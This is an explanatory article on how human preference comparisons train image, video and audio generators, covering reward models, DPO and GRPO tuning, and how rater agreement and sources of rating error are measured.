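# How reliable human preference data is for training image, video and audio generators

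## How human comparisons are used to train image and audio generators

Image, video and audio generators turn a written prompt into a picture, a clip, a spoken sentence or a piece of music. Developers usually build them in stages. They train the model on a very large collection of existing works, often train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and then tune it on preference data. Each record in this data shows which of two or more outputs for the same prompt a person preferred. The raters may be paid annotators, experts or ordinary users.

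This last stage is now common practice for leading image models. *Wan-Image* (2026) describes it for one family of generators. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tuned two already strong models using about five million votes from Arena, a site where visitors choose between pictures from unnamed generators. A generator trained on such votes also learns from any that are careless, contradictory or based on the wrong criteria.

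### Why developers ask people

In the early stages of training, generators are rewarded for imitation. A typical image generator learns by removing noise that its developers have added to real pictures, and its training error is the squared difference between the noise it predicts and the noise they added. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* that this objective gives little guidance on whether a scene is coherent or attractive. Error measured pixel by pixel has a more obvious flaw, which is that it can disagree with how people judge a picture. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes many of the pixel values, though nobody will mind. Blurring it slightly may produce only a small error while making it look much worse.

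Speech has a similar problem, because one sentence has many correct readings. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, gives the example of "I like apples", where a speaker may stress any one of the three words. No person would produce the average of those readings. Scoring speech by its distance from a single reference recording therefore penalizes a good reading that stresses another word.

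Word error rate counts the mistakes in a speech recogniser's transcript of the generated voice, so it needs no reference recording. It measures little beyond intelligibility. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Korean text-to-speech model for a low character error rate, together with a term for how probable its output was. The error rate fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, the lowest of any system they tested. But pitch flattened towards a monotone, and the tuned voice came last of the nine that listeners compared. The listening test was small, with 596 votes from 27 people, but the voice's rating fell a long way, from 1150 to 754.

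Measures that compare whole collections do not solve the problem either. The Fréchet inception distance, long the usual score for image generators, compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared its ranking of six generators with a human ranking and found a rank correlation of 0.09, close to none. DALL-E 2 ranked first on distance but third with the human judges, while Openjourney ranked fifth on distance but first with the judges. The exact figure means little, because there were only six models and the two rankings used different prompts, but it does not support using the distance as a substitute for human preference. In audio, *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality, fails on the output of modern neural synthesisers.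 Music is even harder to score automatically. Earlier attempts to score musicality relied on rules from music theory, which *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) describes as incomplete and sometimes contradictory.

### From one comparison to a tuned generator

For example, a generator given the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door" makes two pictures, A and B, from different random starting points, and a rater picks A.

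Developers collect these comparisons in different ways. For ImageReward, trained annotators scored four to nine pictures per prompt on fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked them. A ranking of k pictures yields up to k(k−1)/2 pairs, and the rankings for 8,878 prompts yielded 136,892 pairs. Cideron and colleagues gave visitors to a public demonstration two 20-second music clips and let them award a trophy to one. They gave no instructions on what to listen for, kept only votes from people who had played both clips, and ended with 300,000 pairs.

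No panel could judge every picture that tuning will produce, so developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. They usually start from a network that already handles pictures or sound. Cideron and colleagues found that a music reward model trained from scratch predicted preferences no better than chance. The link between scores and votes is the Bradley–Terry model:

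P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each pair the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. From the difference of 0.8, the formula gives A a 69% chance of winning. The rater chose A, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater had chosen B, the loss would have been −log 0.31, or 1.17. The gradient, which sets the size of the correction to the score difference, is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A mistaken click on a pair like this one therefore produces a correction more than twice as large as a correct click.

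The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. The formula also treats a split vote as a near tie in quality. If 69 raters in 100 choose A, the loss over all the votes is lowest when A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, whether the other 31 raters were inattentive or preferred B. Elo ratings on public leaderboards use the same curve in different units. Ban and colleagues tuned the image model FLUX.2-dev partly on votes and partly on automatic checklists. Their version scored 69 Elo points higher than the original, which is equivalent to winning about 60% of head-to-head votes.

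Some developers prefer ratings of single outputs to comparisons. Xu, Gao and colleagues on the Qwen image team (*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, 2026) trained one reward model on pairs of pictures and another on five-point scores for individual pictures, using the same kind of network and pictures from the same pool. They judged that the model trained on scores led to better images, and as evidence they published a side-by-side comparison of sample pictures. They suggest that a score records how good a picture is, while a pair records only which is better. Broukhim and colleagues, however, argue that people struggle to use an absolute scale consistently and find it easier to say which of two things is better.

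With a reward model in hand, developers adjust the generator so that its outputs score higher. In the bicycle example, pictures like A become more probable and pictures like B less so. The reward model has learned from a limited range of pictures, however, and its scores mean little far outside that range. The usual objective, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out in *When Preferences Diverge*, therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

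average reward − β × KL(tuned generator ‖ original generator)

The KL divergence is zero when the two generators give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. When Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, removed the penalty while training on a preference score, the pictures converged on a single style and different random seeds gave nearly identical results. Even with a penalty, long training can raise the reward while people stop liking the outputs more, or like them less, a failure known as over-optimisation.

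### Tuning a diffusion model

Most image and video generators, and some audio generators, are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and turn it into a finished output over a series of steps. The standard methods for tuning language models need the probability of the finished output, which these models don't compute. Developers have found three main ways to work around this.

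**Back-propagation through the reward.** Because a reward model is a neural network, a developer can calculate how each small change in a picture would alter its score, and use that to adjust the generator's weights. *ImageReward* does this with a method called reward feedback learning. In a 40-step generation, the score of the predicted final picture was largely uninformative during the first 15 steps and separated good outputs from bad ones after about 30. Xu and colleagues therefore run the generator to a random step between 30 and 40, predict the final picture from there, score it, and pass the gradient back through that one step. Always using the last step made training unstable. They also keep training on ordinary captioned pictures, instead of using a KL term, to limit how far the generator drifts. DRaFT, a related method that Ma and colleagues describe, passes the gradient back through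 the chain of denoising steps, and its variant DRaFT-K does so through only the final K steps. These methods give the generator a detailed signal, but they need a reward that has a gradient.

**Reinforcement learning on groups of samples.** Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs only the score itself. The generator makes several pictures for one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and each picture receives an advantage:

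advantage = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the steps that led to above-average pictures more probable and the others less so. This was difficult with flow-matching models because their path is fixed after the initial noise, which leaves no alternative steps to explore. Liu and colleagues add fresh randomness at each step without changing the overall spread of outputs at any noise level. The penalty for drifting from the original model then reduces to a weighted squared difference between the directions that the tuned and original models predict. To save time, they use 10 steps in training and 40 in normal use.

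Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the scores. Four pictures with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 receive advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Four with rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 receive the same advantages, even if gaps that small are only error in the reward model. The Qwen team filter their training prompts by the range of rewards within a group.

**Direct preference optimisation.** DPO does without a separate reward model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the practical reasons for wanting this: reinforcement learning is unstable, needs fresh samples for every update, and requires developers to keep several large models running. The derivation starts from the objective above. The generator that maximises it gives each output x the probability π(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where π₀ is the original generator and Z is a constant for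 each prompt. Solving for the reward gives r(x) = β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and Z cancels, because only the difference between two rewards counts. For a winner W and a loser L, what remains is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(W)/π₀(W)] − β log[π(L)/π₀(L)])

A developer can minimise this directly on the rater's choices. For a diffusion model the probabilities π(W) and π(L) would require whole paths from noise to picture. Diffusion-DPO, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains, replaces the exact loss with an upper bound and then approximates each step's probability by an ordinary denoising error:

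loss = −log σ(−βTω [(e(W) − e₀(W)) − (e(L) − e₀(L))])

Here e is the tuned model's squared error in predicting the noise added to a picture, e₀ is the same error for the original model, T is the number of steps, and ω is a weight that depends on the noise level. The developer adds noise to both bicycle pictures and has the tuned and original models predict it. The loss falls when tuning has improved the prediction for A relative to the prediction for B.

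The same three methods serve video. Ma and colleagues list VADER for reward gradients, DanceGRPO for groups and VideoDPO for direct optimisation.

### Tuning an autoregressive audio model

Many speech and music generators work more like language models. A codec, a learned compression scheme, converts sound into a sequence of discrete tokens, and the generator predicts them one at a time. *Breaking the Quality–Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* (2026) notes that predicting the next token well does not guarantee natural-sounding speech. Because the probability of a whole clip is the product of its token probabilities, reinforcement learning and DPO apply without the approximations that diffusion requires. Reward gradients are harder to use, because back-propagation relies on differentiable steps and choosing a discrete token is not one. However, Shin and colleagues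 cite one method, DiffRO, that optimises differentiable rewards over codec tokens.

Cideron and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. It raises the probability of the tokens in clips that score above a running estimate of the expected reward and lowers it for the rest, while a KL penalty keeps the model close to the original. Researchers have since applied group-based training to speech. *M5-TTS* (2026) generates eight candidates for each of 32 prompts, or 256 utterances per update, with a KL weight of 0.01, though it rewards automatic measures such as speaker similarity. This training takes considerable computation because the system has to synthesise each sample before scoring it, according to *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026).

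DPO can work with very few labels, though in one test the gain was small and inconsistent. Shin and colleagues started again from the Korean voice as it was before the error-rate training and collected 200 human preference pairs in each of three rounds, using the previous round's model as the reference. Listeners rated the voice at 1190 after the second round, compared with 1150 for the untuned voice, but rated it below the untuned voice after the first and third rounds.

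The choice of β can greatly affect the results. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) used recordings of human readers as the winners and the model's own speech as the losers. With β at 0.1, DPO gave a word error rate of 4.59%, slightly worse than the untuned model's 3.87%. With β at 0.01, which weakens the penalty for drifting from the untuned model, the rate rose to 29.78%. Results with two other preference losses barely changed between the same settings, so the damage depended on the loss as well as on β.

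### What "reliable" can mean

A label can be reliable in three senses, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

A rater may not give the same answer twice. Someone who chose A from the two bicycle pictures may choose B next week. The pictures may be almost equally good, or the rater may have been tired or clicking at random. Showing the same person the same pair again reveals this kind of error.

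Two raters can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two causes. Sometimes an annotator makes a mistake, such as picking the picture that is plainly worse in both quality and fit to the prompt. Other times raters have different tastes, as with two fantasy portraits that divided a panel of participants. These causes can't be told apart in a data set with one vote per pair. The difference matters because a mistake is worth discarding, while a minority taste is accurate information about the rater who holds it.

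Human comparisons are valid, in the psychometric sense, if they track what the generator should be doing. Raters can be consistent and unanimous without meeting that standard. For example, they might all prefer the sharper of two bicycle pictures and overlook that it shows a green door when the prompt asked for another color. Ban and colleagues found that pairwise votes carry little information about whether a picture includes every requested object. They kept the votes but added a second reward, built from 182,000 yes-or-no questions about whether pictures met the demands of 10,000 prompts. Validity also depends on the instructions raters receive. The Qwen annotators compared pictures first on fit to the prompt, then on distortion, then on texture and finally on appeal, so when both pictures match the prompt and have no distortion, the vote reflects only texture and appeal. The choice of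 raters matters too. Cideron and colleagues warn that paid raters may not represent the listeners who use a music generator, so they collected votes from users.

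## How rater agreement is measured and where disagreement comes from

If two raters judge the same 100 pairs of pictures and choose the same picture in 70 of them, their agreement rate is 70%. With a larger panel, researchers usually compare every vote on a pair with every other vote. If ten people judge the two bicycle pictures and seven choose A, their votes form 45 pairings. Both people chose A in 21 of these and B in 3, so the agreement rate is 24 out of 45, or 53%. Some studies instead report how often raters side with the majority, which is 70% for the same ten votes. The two figures are easy to confuse, and the majority figure is usually higher.

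### Allowing for chance

Some matches between raters are luck. Two people who ignored the pictures and tossed coins would still agree on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two raters, is

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_c is the agreement rate expected if each rater kept their own mix of answers but gave them without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

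Kappa can be low despite a high agreement rate when nearly all the answers are the same. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show this with two examiners who judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs were sound enough for breeding. The researchers then changed the matching votes so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, without changing the seven disagreements.

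| | Real votes | Rebalanced votes |
|---|---|---|
| Both examiners say yes | 52 | 27 |
| Only the first says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second says yes | 1 | 1 |
| Both say no | 1 | 26 |
| Agreement rate | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 86% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.18 | 0.77 |

In the real votes, the first examiner said yes 58 times and the second 53 times. Chance agreement is therefore (58/60 × 53/60) + (2/60 × 7/60), or 0.86, which leaves little room for the examiners to agree more often than chance. The low kappa does reflect how little they agreed about which eyes were bad, since they gave nine "no" verdicts between them and coincided on only one eye. But a kappa that rests on so few cases is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.38. Kappa would have the same problem if raters checked generated hands for extra fingers and nearly all the hands were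 normal.

All kappa-like measures share this problem, according to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, so switching to a related statistic doesn't remove it. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each answer, which here gives 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no".

When raters choose between two outputs, the problem mostly disappears if the software shuffles which output appears on the left. Raters then choose left and right about equally often, chance agreement is near 50%, and kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. For example, 70% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.40. The problem returns if an analyst labels the votes "new model" and "old model" instead of "left" and "right". If both raters prefer the new model in 90% of pairs, chance agreement is 82%, and even 88% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.33.

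Chance agreement also depends on how many answers the raters can give. If raters use all the answers equally often, they agree by chance 50% of the time with two options, 33% with three and 20% with five. An observed agreement rate of 60% then gives a kappa of 0.20, 0.40 or 0.50, respectively. A tie button also changes the observed rate, because two raters who both see no difference will agree if they can call it a tie, but only half the time if they have to pick a side. Published figures of 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for chatbot replies and 60% for music are therefore not directly comparable, as Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) warn in *Same Words, Different Judgments*.

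Fleiss' kappa extends the correction to panels in which different people rate different items. Krippendorff's alpha is more general still. It can handle any number of raters, missing votes and several types of answer:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The analyst's choice of how to measure disagreement can change the result a great deal. For unordered labels, any two different answers count as equally far apart. For scores, the usual measure is the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts much less than a 1 against a 5. Broukhim and colleagues had one set of listeners judge spoken replies and obtained an alpha of 0.315 for slider ratings, 0.157 for preferences with a tie placed between A and B, and 0.010 for the same preferences treated as unordered labels. They attribute the last figure to their design, which varied the playing order between listeners,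 so two people who liked the same reply could record opposite letters.

The labels for values of these statistics, such as "fair" for a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, are conventions. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary.

### Agreement on scores, and the value of more raters

When raters give scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its simplest form it is

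ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + error variance)

If half of the variation in a set of scores comes from real differences between the pictures and half from the raters, the ICC is 0.5. A common rule of thumb, set out for clinical measurement by Koo and Li (2016) in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, rates values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. Koo and Li apply these grades to the confidence interval, not just to the estimate.

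The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has ten forms, and the choice between measuring consistency and measuring absolute agreement matters a good deal for preference training. If one rater scores four pictures 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, their agreement rate is zero, even though they rank the pictures identically and put the same distances between them. An ICC for consistency, which disregards a constant gap between raters, is 1. An ICC for absolute agreement, which counts the gap as error, is 0.77. Consistency is the relevant form when each rater compares two outputs, because a rater's generosity raises both scores. Absolute agreement matters when developers pool single scores from different people, as they do when they train a reward model on five-point ratings.

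An ICC can also be low because the items being rated differ little from one another, as Koo and Li note. For example, raters with an error variance of 0.5 would have an ICC of 0.67 on a mixture of good and bad pictures with a variance of 1.0, but 0.29 on pictures from several strong generators with a variance of 0.2. So a fall in reliability from one year's data to the next may mean only that the generators have become harder to tell apart.

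Averaging over several raters leaves the differences between items in place and shrinks the error, provided that the raters' errors are independent. With k raters the error variance falls to 1/k of its former size. Written in terms of the single-rater ICC, r, this gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Broukhim and colleagues measured a single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.312 for spoken replies. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging three raters would raise reliability to about 0.58, and averaging nine would raise it to 0.80. Reaching 0.90 would take about 20 raters, so the increase from 0.80 to 0.90 would require about 11 more raters, compared with 8 for the increase from 0.31 to 0.80.

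A reliability figure means little unless the reader knows which of these quantities it describes. For example, *HDR or SDR?* (2023), a study of video quality on television sets, repeatedly split its viewers into two random halves and correlated the halves' average scores. The median correlation was between 0.93 and 0.95. That is high, but it describes the averages rather than any single viewer's scores, and the researchers had first rescaled each viewer's scores to remove differences in generosity. In a preference data set with one vote per pair, each label has the reliability of one rater, however many people contributed to the set.

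The formula offers no protection against an error that most raters share, because adding raters then brings the average closer to the wrong answer.

### What goes into a rating

Statistics of this kind give the amount of disagreement but not its source. To find the source, researchers divide each rating into parts. Li and Bampis (2016), in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, did this for viewers of compressed video, who often score on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). In words, their model is

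rating = quality of the item + leniency of the rater + inconsistency of the rater + ambiguity of the content

Quality is the score an average viewer would give. Leniency is a fixed amount for each rater, positive for generous people and negative for picky ones. The last two terms are random errors that average zero. The rater's error has a standard deviation v that depends on who is rating, and the content's error has a standard deviation a that depends on the scene. The two variances add, so for a steady viewer with v = 0.4 and a clear scene with a = 0.3, ratings typically differ from the expected score by 0.5, the square root of 0.16 + 0.09. For the same viewer and a confusing scene with a = 0.8, they differ by about 0.9.

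Li and Bampis mention dark, rippling water as hard to judge and a bright blue sky as easy. They estimate all the unknowns in their model together by choosing the values that make the observed scores most probable. In data from Netflix, the most ambiguous content was a scene with a toddler at a fountain, which was already known to be difficult to evaluate. The data also included four viewers whose scores had been scrambled by a software fault, and the fitted model identified them. With these corrupted scores included, the method needed fewer viewers than plain averaging to come close to its own full-panel result. On another data set it performed about the same as plain averaging, so it seems most useful when some raters are unreliable.

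*A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) drops the ambiguity term from the earlier model to make the estimates faster and more stable. An item's estimated quality is the average of its scores after subtracting each rater's leniency, with each score weighted by 1/v², where v is the rater's inconsistency. Suppose a picture gets a 4 from a steady rater, a 5 from another steady rater who usually scores one point too high, and a 1 from an erratic rater. If v is 0.5 for the steady raters and 2 for the erratic one, the weights are 4, 4 and 0.25. The plain average is 3.3. After the generous rater's 5 is corrected to 4, the weighted average is 3.9.

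Leniency is the easiest source of disagreement to remove. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) estimates it by comparing a rater's scores with the average that other people gave the same recordings. Some raters also use only a narrow part of the scale, or mostly its extremes, and the researchers correct for this by fitting a straight line to each rater's scores. But leniency can only be measured relative to the rest of the panel. Li and colleagues point out that adding a point to every rater's leniency and subtracting a point from every item's quality fits the data equally well, so they set the average leniency to zero by convention.

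### From impressions to comparisons

The psychologist Louis Thurstone described the same kind of randomness for comparisons in 1927. In his model, looking at an item produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average. The rater prefers whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. If the impressions follow independent normal distributions, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((q_A − q_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

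where q is an item's average impression, s is the spread of its impressions, and Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve below a value. The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with the similar logistic curve. It also has no separate term for spread, so a small quality difference between two clear pictures and a larger difference between two confusing ones can receive the same score gap.

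If A is better than B by 0.5 and the spread of each impression is 1, a rater will choose A 64% of the time, and two such raters will agree 54% of the time. Halving the spread raises these figures to 76% and about 64%. The raters sometimes disagree even though neither is careless or has unusual tastes. Leniency doesn't affect these figures because it raises both impressions equally, which is one of the main arguments for collecting comparisons.

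On rating scales, the spread of opinion also depends on where an item falls. Hoßfeld, Schatz and Egger proposed in 2011 that the variance of the votes follows a parabola:

variance = a × (MOS − 1) × (5 − MOS)

The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average rating on the five-point scale. A parabola models the variance of the votes at each MOS. It is highest at a MOS of 3 and falls to zero at 1 and 5, and the parameter *a* sets its height. With *a* = 0.2, the standard deviation of the votes is 0.89 at a MOS of 3 and 0.59 at 4.5. *KonVid-150k* (2019) reports values of *a* between 0.14 and 0.21 for three sets of videos. Pieper and Voran's *A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances* (2026) reports values between 0.145 and 0.255 for 16 sets of speech, image and video ratings.

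This pattern is partly arithmetic. A recording can have a MOS of 5 only if everyone gave it a 5, so agreement at the ends of the scale doesn't show that raters are more certain there. Pieper and Voran also show that the simple parabola cannot be exactly right. Whole-number votes that average 1.1 have a variance of at least 0.09, but the formula with a = 0.2 gives 0.078. They fit a curve that is flatter in the middle. Votes still vary most near the middle of the scale, so middling items need more votes than very good or very bad ones for an equally precise average. At a MOS of 3 with a = 0.2, an average of five votes has a standard error of 0.40, compared with 0.18 for 24 votes. The number of votes per file is one limit on how closely a MOS can match true quality, according to *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026).

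The distribution of votes can show more than their variance does. In the speech data set with the least spread, 28% of the files had all their votes on one pair of neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4. At the other extreme, a file may receive many 1s and many 5s. Pieper and Voran calculate that a value of a above 0.54 suggests raters have split into groups with different opinions. They regard this as a warning of poor test design or poor rating. That is reasonable when people rate the quality of a phone line, but a split may be normal when they rate a surreal portrait.

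### Standards for controlling the sources of error

Telephone and broadcasting engineers faced these problems long before generators existed. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes their standard test procedures, and researchers now apply several of them to generated media.

Most speech listening tests derive from ITU-T P.800, published in 1996, in which listeners in controlled conditions hear one recording at a time and rate it from 1 to 5. P.808 adapts this to online workers, whose rooms and equipment the experimenter can't control, by adding checks on hearing and surroundings, a training round, and questions with known answers. P.910 covers video and includes a method in which viewers see the original clip before the degraded one and rate how annoying the damage is. Another method hides the original among the test clips. Subtracting a clip's rating from its hidden original's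 rating removes the rater's leniency and some of the effect of the clip's content.

BT.500, the standard for television pictures, has a rule for removing unreliable viewers. For each clip, an analyst counts a viewer's score as extreme if it is at least two standard deviations from the panel's mean, or about 4.5 if the scores are far from bell-shaped. The analyst drops a viewer if at least 5% of that person's scores are extreme and the extreme scores fall above and below the mean in roughly similar numbers. A harsh viewer whose extreme scores are all low therefore stays in, which makes sense because harshness is a fixed habit, not a sign of inattention.

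Li and colleagues criticise the rule for discarding all of a rejected viewer's ratings and using fixed thresholds. It also caught only some of the bad viewers when there were many, because outliers widen the standard deviation used to identify them. Another standard, P.913, instead corrects each viewer's scores by subtracting their average deviation from the panel. The ITU has since adopted a maximum-likelihood method like the one Li and Bampis proposed. *HDR or SDR?* used it as part of P.910, as did *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Rendered Human Avatar Videos* (2024). The method treats a person's leniency and inconsistency as the same for every clip, so it cannot represent someone who is harsh only about cartoons. According to the video-software company Fora Soft, a new edition of P.910 absorbed P.913 in July 2026.

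In MUSHRA, an ITU method for testing audio, listeners rate several versions of a passage side by side. One is a hidden copy of the original, and at least one is an anchor, a deliberately poor version that fixes the low end of the scale. This works well for a compressed song, which can be compared with the original recording, but a picture generated from the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door" has no original. Developers can still borrow the screening, training rounds and random ordering from MUSHRA and similar standards, but the strongest safeguard in several of them requires an original, which generated output usually lacks.

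### Order, fatigue and the range of items

Ratings also depend on the order in which people judge the outputs. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, people rated two replies in sequence on a scale from 1 to 100 and gave the second an average of 2.6 points more than the first. The effect did not differ significantly between listening and reading. It is small but could easily decide a near-tie. Random ordering stops the effect from favouring one generator overall but does not remove it from individual votes.

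Raters in the same experiment showed no sign of fatigue. Their ratings stayed stable over 20 trials even as they worked faster, which the researchers interpret as growing efficiency. But the 20 audio trials took about 45 minutes in total, and annotators who label pictures for days may behave differently.

The range of items being rated has a much larger effect. Raters tend to spread their scores over the whole scale whatever they are rating, which researchers call range-equalising bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, using recordings from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesisers but also some human speakers. An earlier test had included all 187 sources. The new tests used only the best 93, then the best 46, 23 and 11, with different listeners each time.

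Cooper and Yamagishi conclude from the overall pattern that a speech synthesiser's mean opinion score (MOS) may fall by up to about a point in a test with a narrower range of quality. When listeners heard only the top 11 systems from the original test, they gave many recordings the lowest score, which no recording from those systems had received before. One synthesiser lost 1.28 points on the five-point scale although its recordings had not changed. Listeners still chose high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some absolute sense of quality.

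The narrower test, which included only the top 11 sources, was also more sensitive. It produced 25 statistically significant differences among them, compared with 2 in the original ratings. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.31, but the pairs that swapped places had not differed significantly in the original ratings. When a test covers a wide range of quality, the good systems get similar scores, so their order is mostly noise.

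Anchors reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. Cooper and Yamagishi cite MUSHRA experiments in which scores moved when the mix of good and bad samples changed, even though the anchors stayed the same. They also note that published scores for the speech synthesiser Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. This decline is what one would expect as competing synthesisers improved, but it doesn't prove the bias, because the tests also used different listeners and sentences.

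A score of 3 in one batch of preference data may therefore describe the same quality as a 4 in another. A reward model trained on the pooled scores will learn some of the differences between batches. Comparisons avoid this because raters judge both outputs in the same context. Cooper and Yamagishi describe comparisons as the extreme case of narrowing the range.

### Error, near-ties and taste

Mistakes, near-ties and differences in taste can all produce the same agreement rate. Suppose a very large panel splits 70 to 30 in favour of picture A. No predictor can then match more than 70% of the votes on that pair, a limit that carries over to reward models as the accuracy ceiling. Two people drawn from the panel will agree 58% of the time, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Several quite different panels could produce this vote:

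| What lies behind the 70–30 vote | Two different raters agree | The same rater agrees when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie: everyone leans slightly towards A and chooses it 70% of the time | 58% | 58% |
| Slips: everyone clearly prefers A but records B by mistake 30% of the time | 58% | 58% |
| Carelessness: 60% of raters guess, and the rest always choose A | 58% | 70% on average |
| Taste: 70% of raters always prefer A, and 30% always prefer B | 58% | 100% |

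The last column is what Koo and Li call intrarater reliability. Measuring it requires repeat votes from people who have forgotten their first answers. Repeating the test with a second panel doesn't measure it, because that only checks whether the average result is reproduced. Repeat votes are best analyzed separately for each rater, because an average consistency of 70% might come from a panel of moderately consistent raters or from a mixture of careful raters and guessers.

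Repeating a comparison doesn't show whether a rater who changed their answer made a mistake or found the two options nearly equal. To detect mistakes, a developer can add pairs with an obvious answer, where taste should hardly matter. Broukhim and colleagues began each session with a choice between a coherent reply and a nonsensical one, and seven of the 53 people in the audio group (13%) preferred the nonsensical one. That figure measures error, but one question per person can't show whether a rater was inattentive or just misclicked.

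How a person rates an image can depend on what the image is for. Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction*, asked nine annotators to rate generated pictures from 1 to 4 for use on a T-shirt, in a presentation or as a phone background. Three annotators gave one picture of a hedgehog 4, 3 and 3 for the T-shirt, while three others gave it 1, 3 and 2 for the phone. Using a version of Krippendorff's alpha that compares each annotator with the average of the others, they found agreement of 0.447 for T-shirts, 0.436 for presentations and 0.347 for phone backgrounds. Agreement between the average T-shirt and phone ratings was lower, at 0.293. Some of that gap may come from the annotators, since there were only nine and different people rated a given picture for each use. But if a question leaves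 out the purpose, raters may each imagine a different one, and the resulting disagreement would look like noise.

Developers can screen out errors, but more careful raters won't settle a near-tie, which is accurately recorded as a tie or a probability close to 50%. When raters differ in taste, more votes give a better estimate of how many people hold each view but don't reduce the disagreement. The developer has to either decide whose taste the generator should serve or record who cast each vote.

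Automatic cleaning can confuse raters who have steady but unusual preferences with raters who click at random. Li and colleagues' model defines a rater's inconsistency as the typical distance between their scores and the panel's estimate, after allowing for leniency. Both kinds of rater are equally far from the panel, so both get a low weight.

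## How consistently people judge generated images and video

In the data sets that report agreement, two people comparing the same generated pictures choose the same one about 60% to 93% of the time. Much of that variation depends on which pictures are compared. Raters agree readily when one picture is plainly worse, but much less often when both come from good generators given the same prompt. Agreement also depends on the question, since it is easier to agree on whether a door is blue than on which picture of it is nicer.

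### Annotators and researchers

For the ImageReward project of 2023, Xu and colleagues recruited annotators through a data-labelling company, trained them on written criteria and had inspectors check every annotation. In an early measurement of agreement, they compared the choices of annotators and researchers on 778 pairs of images from 40 further prompts. Two annotators chose the same image in 65.3% of pairs, and two researchers did so in 71.2%. A researcher agreed with a single annotator 65.3% of the time and with the annotators' majority choice 73.4% of the time.

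The annotators' agreement rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.31. The rate would be the same if annotators split 78 to 22 on every pair, though real pairs presumably range from near-ties to near-unanimous choices.

The researchers' six-point lead is uncertain because Xu and colleagues report a spread of ±11.1 points for the researchers' figure and ±5.6 for the annotators'. The research team also wrote the criteria, so its members may have interpreted the instructions more uniformly without being better judges. It is more informative that researchers agreed with the annotators' majority more often than with individual annotators, as one would expect if combining votes cancels some mistakes and personal quirks.

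In the same results, single annotators matched the annotators' majority only 53.9% of the time. People who agree with one another on 65% of pairs should normally agree with their own majority at least as often, so the 53.9% figure is probably a mistake or was calculated differently.

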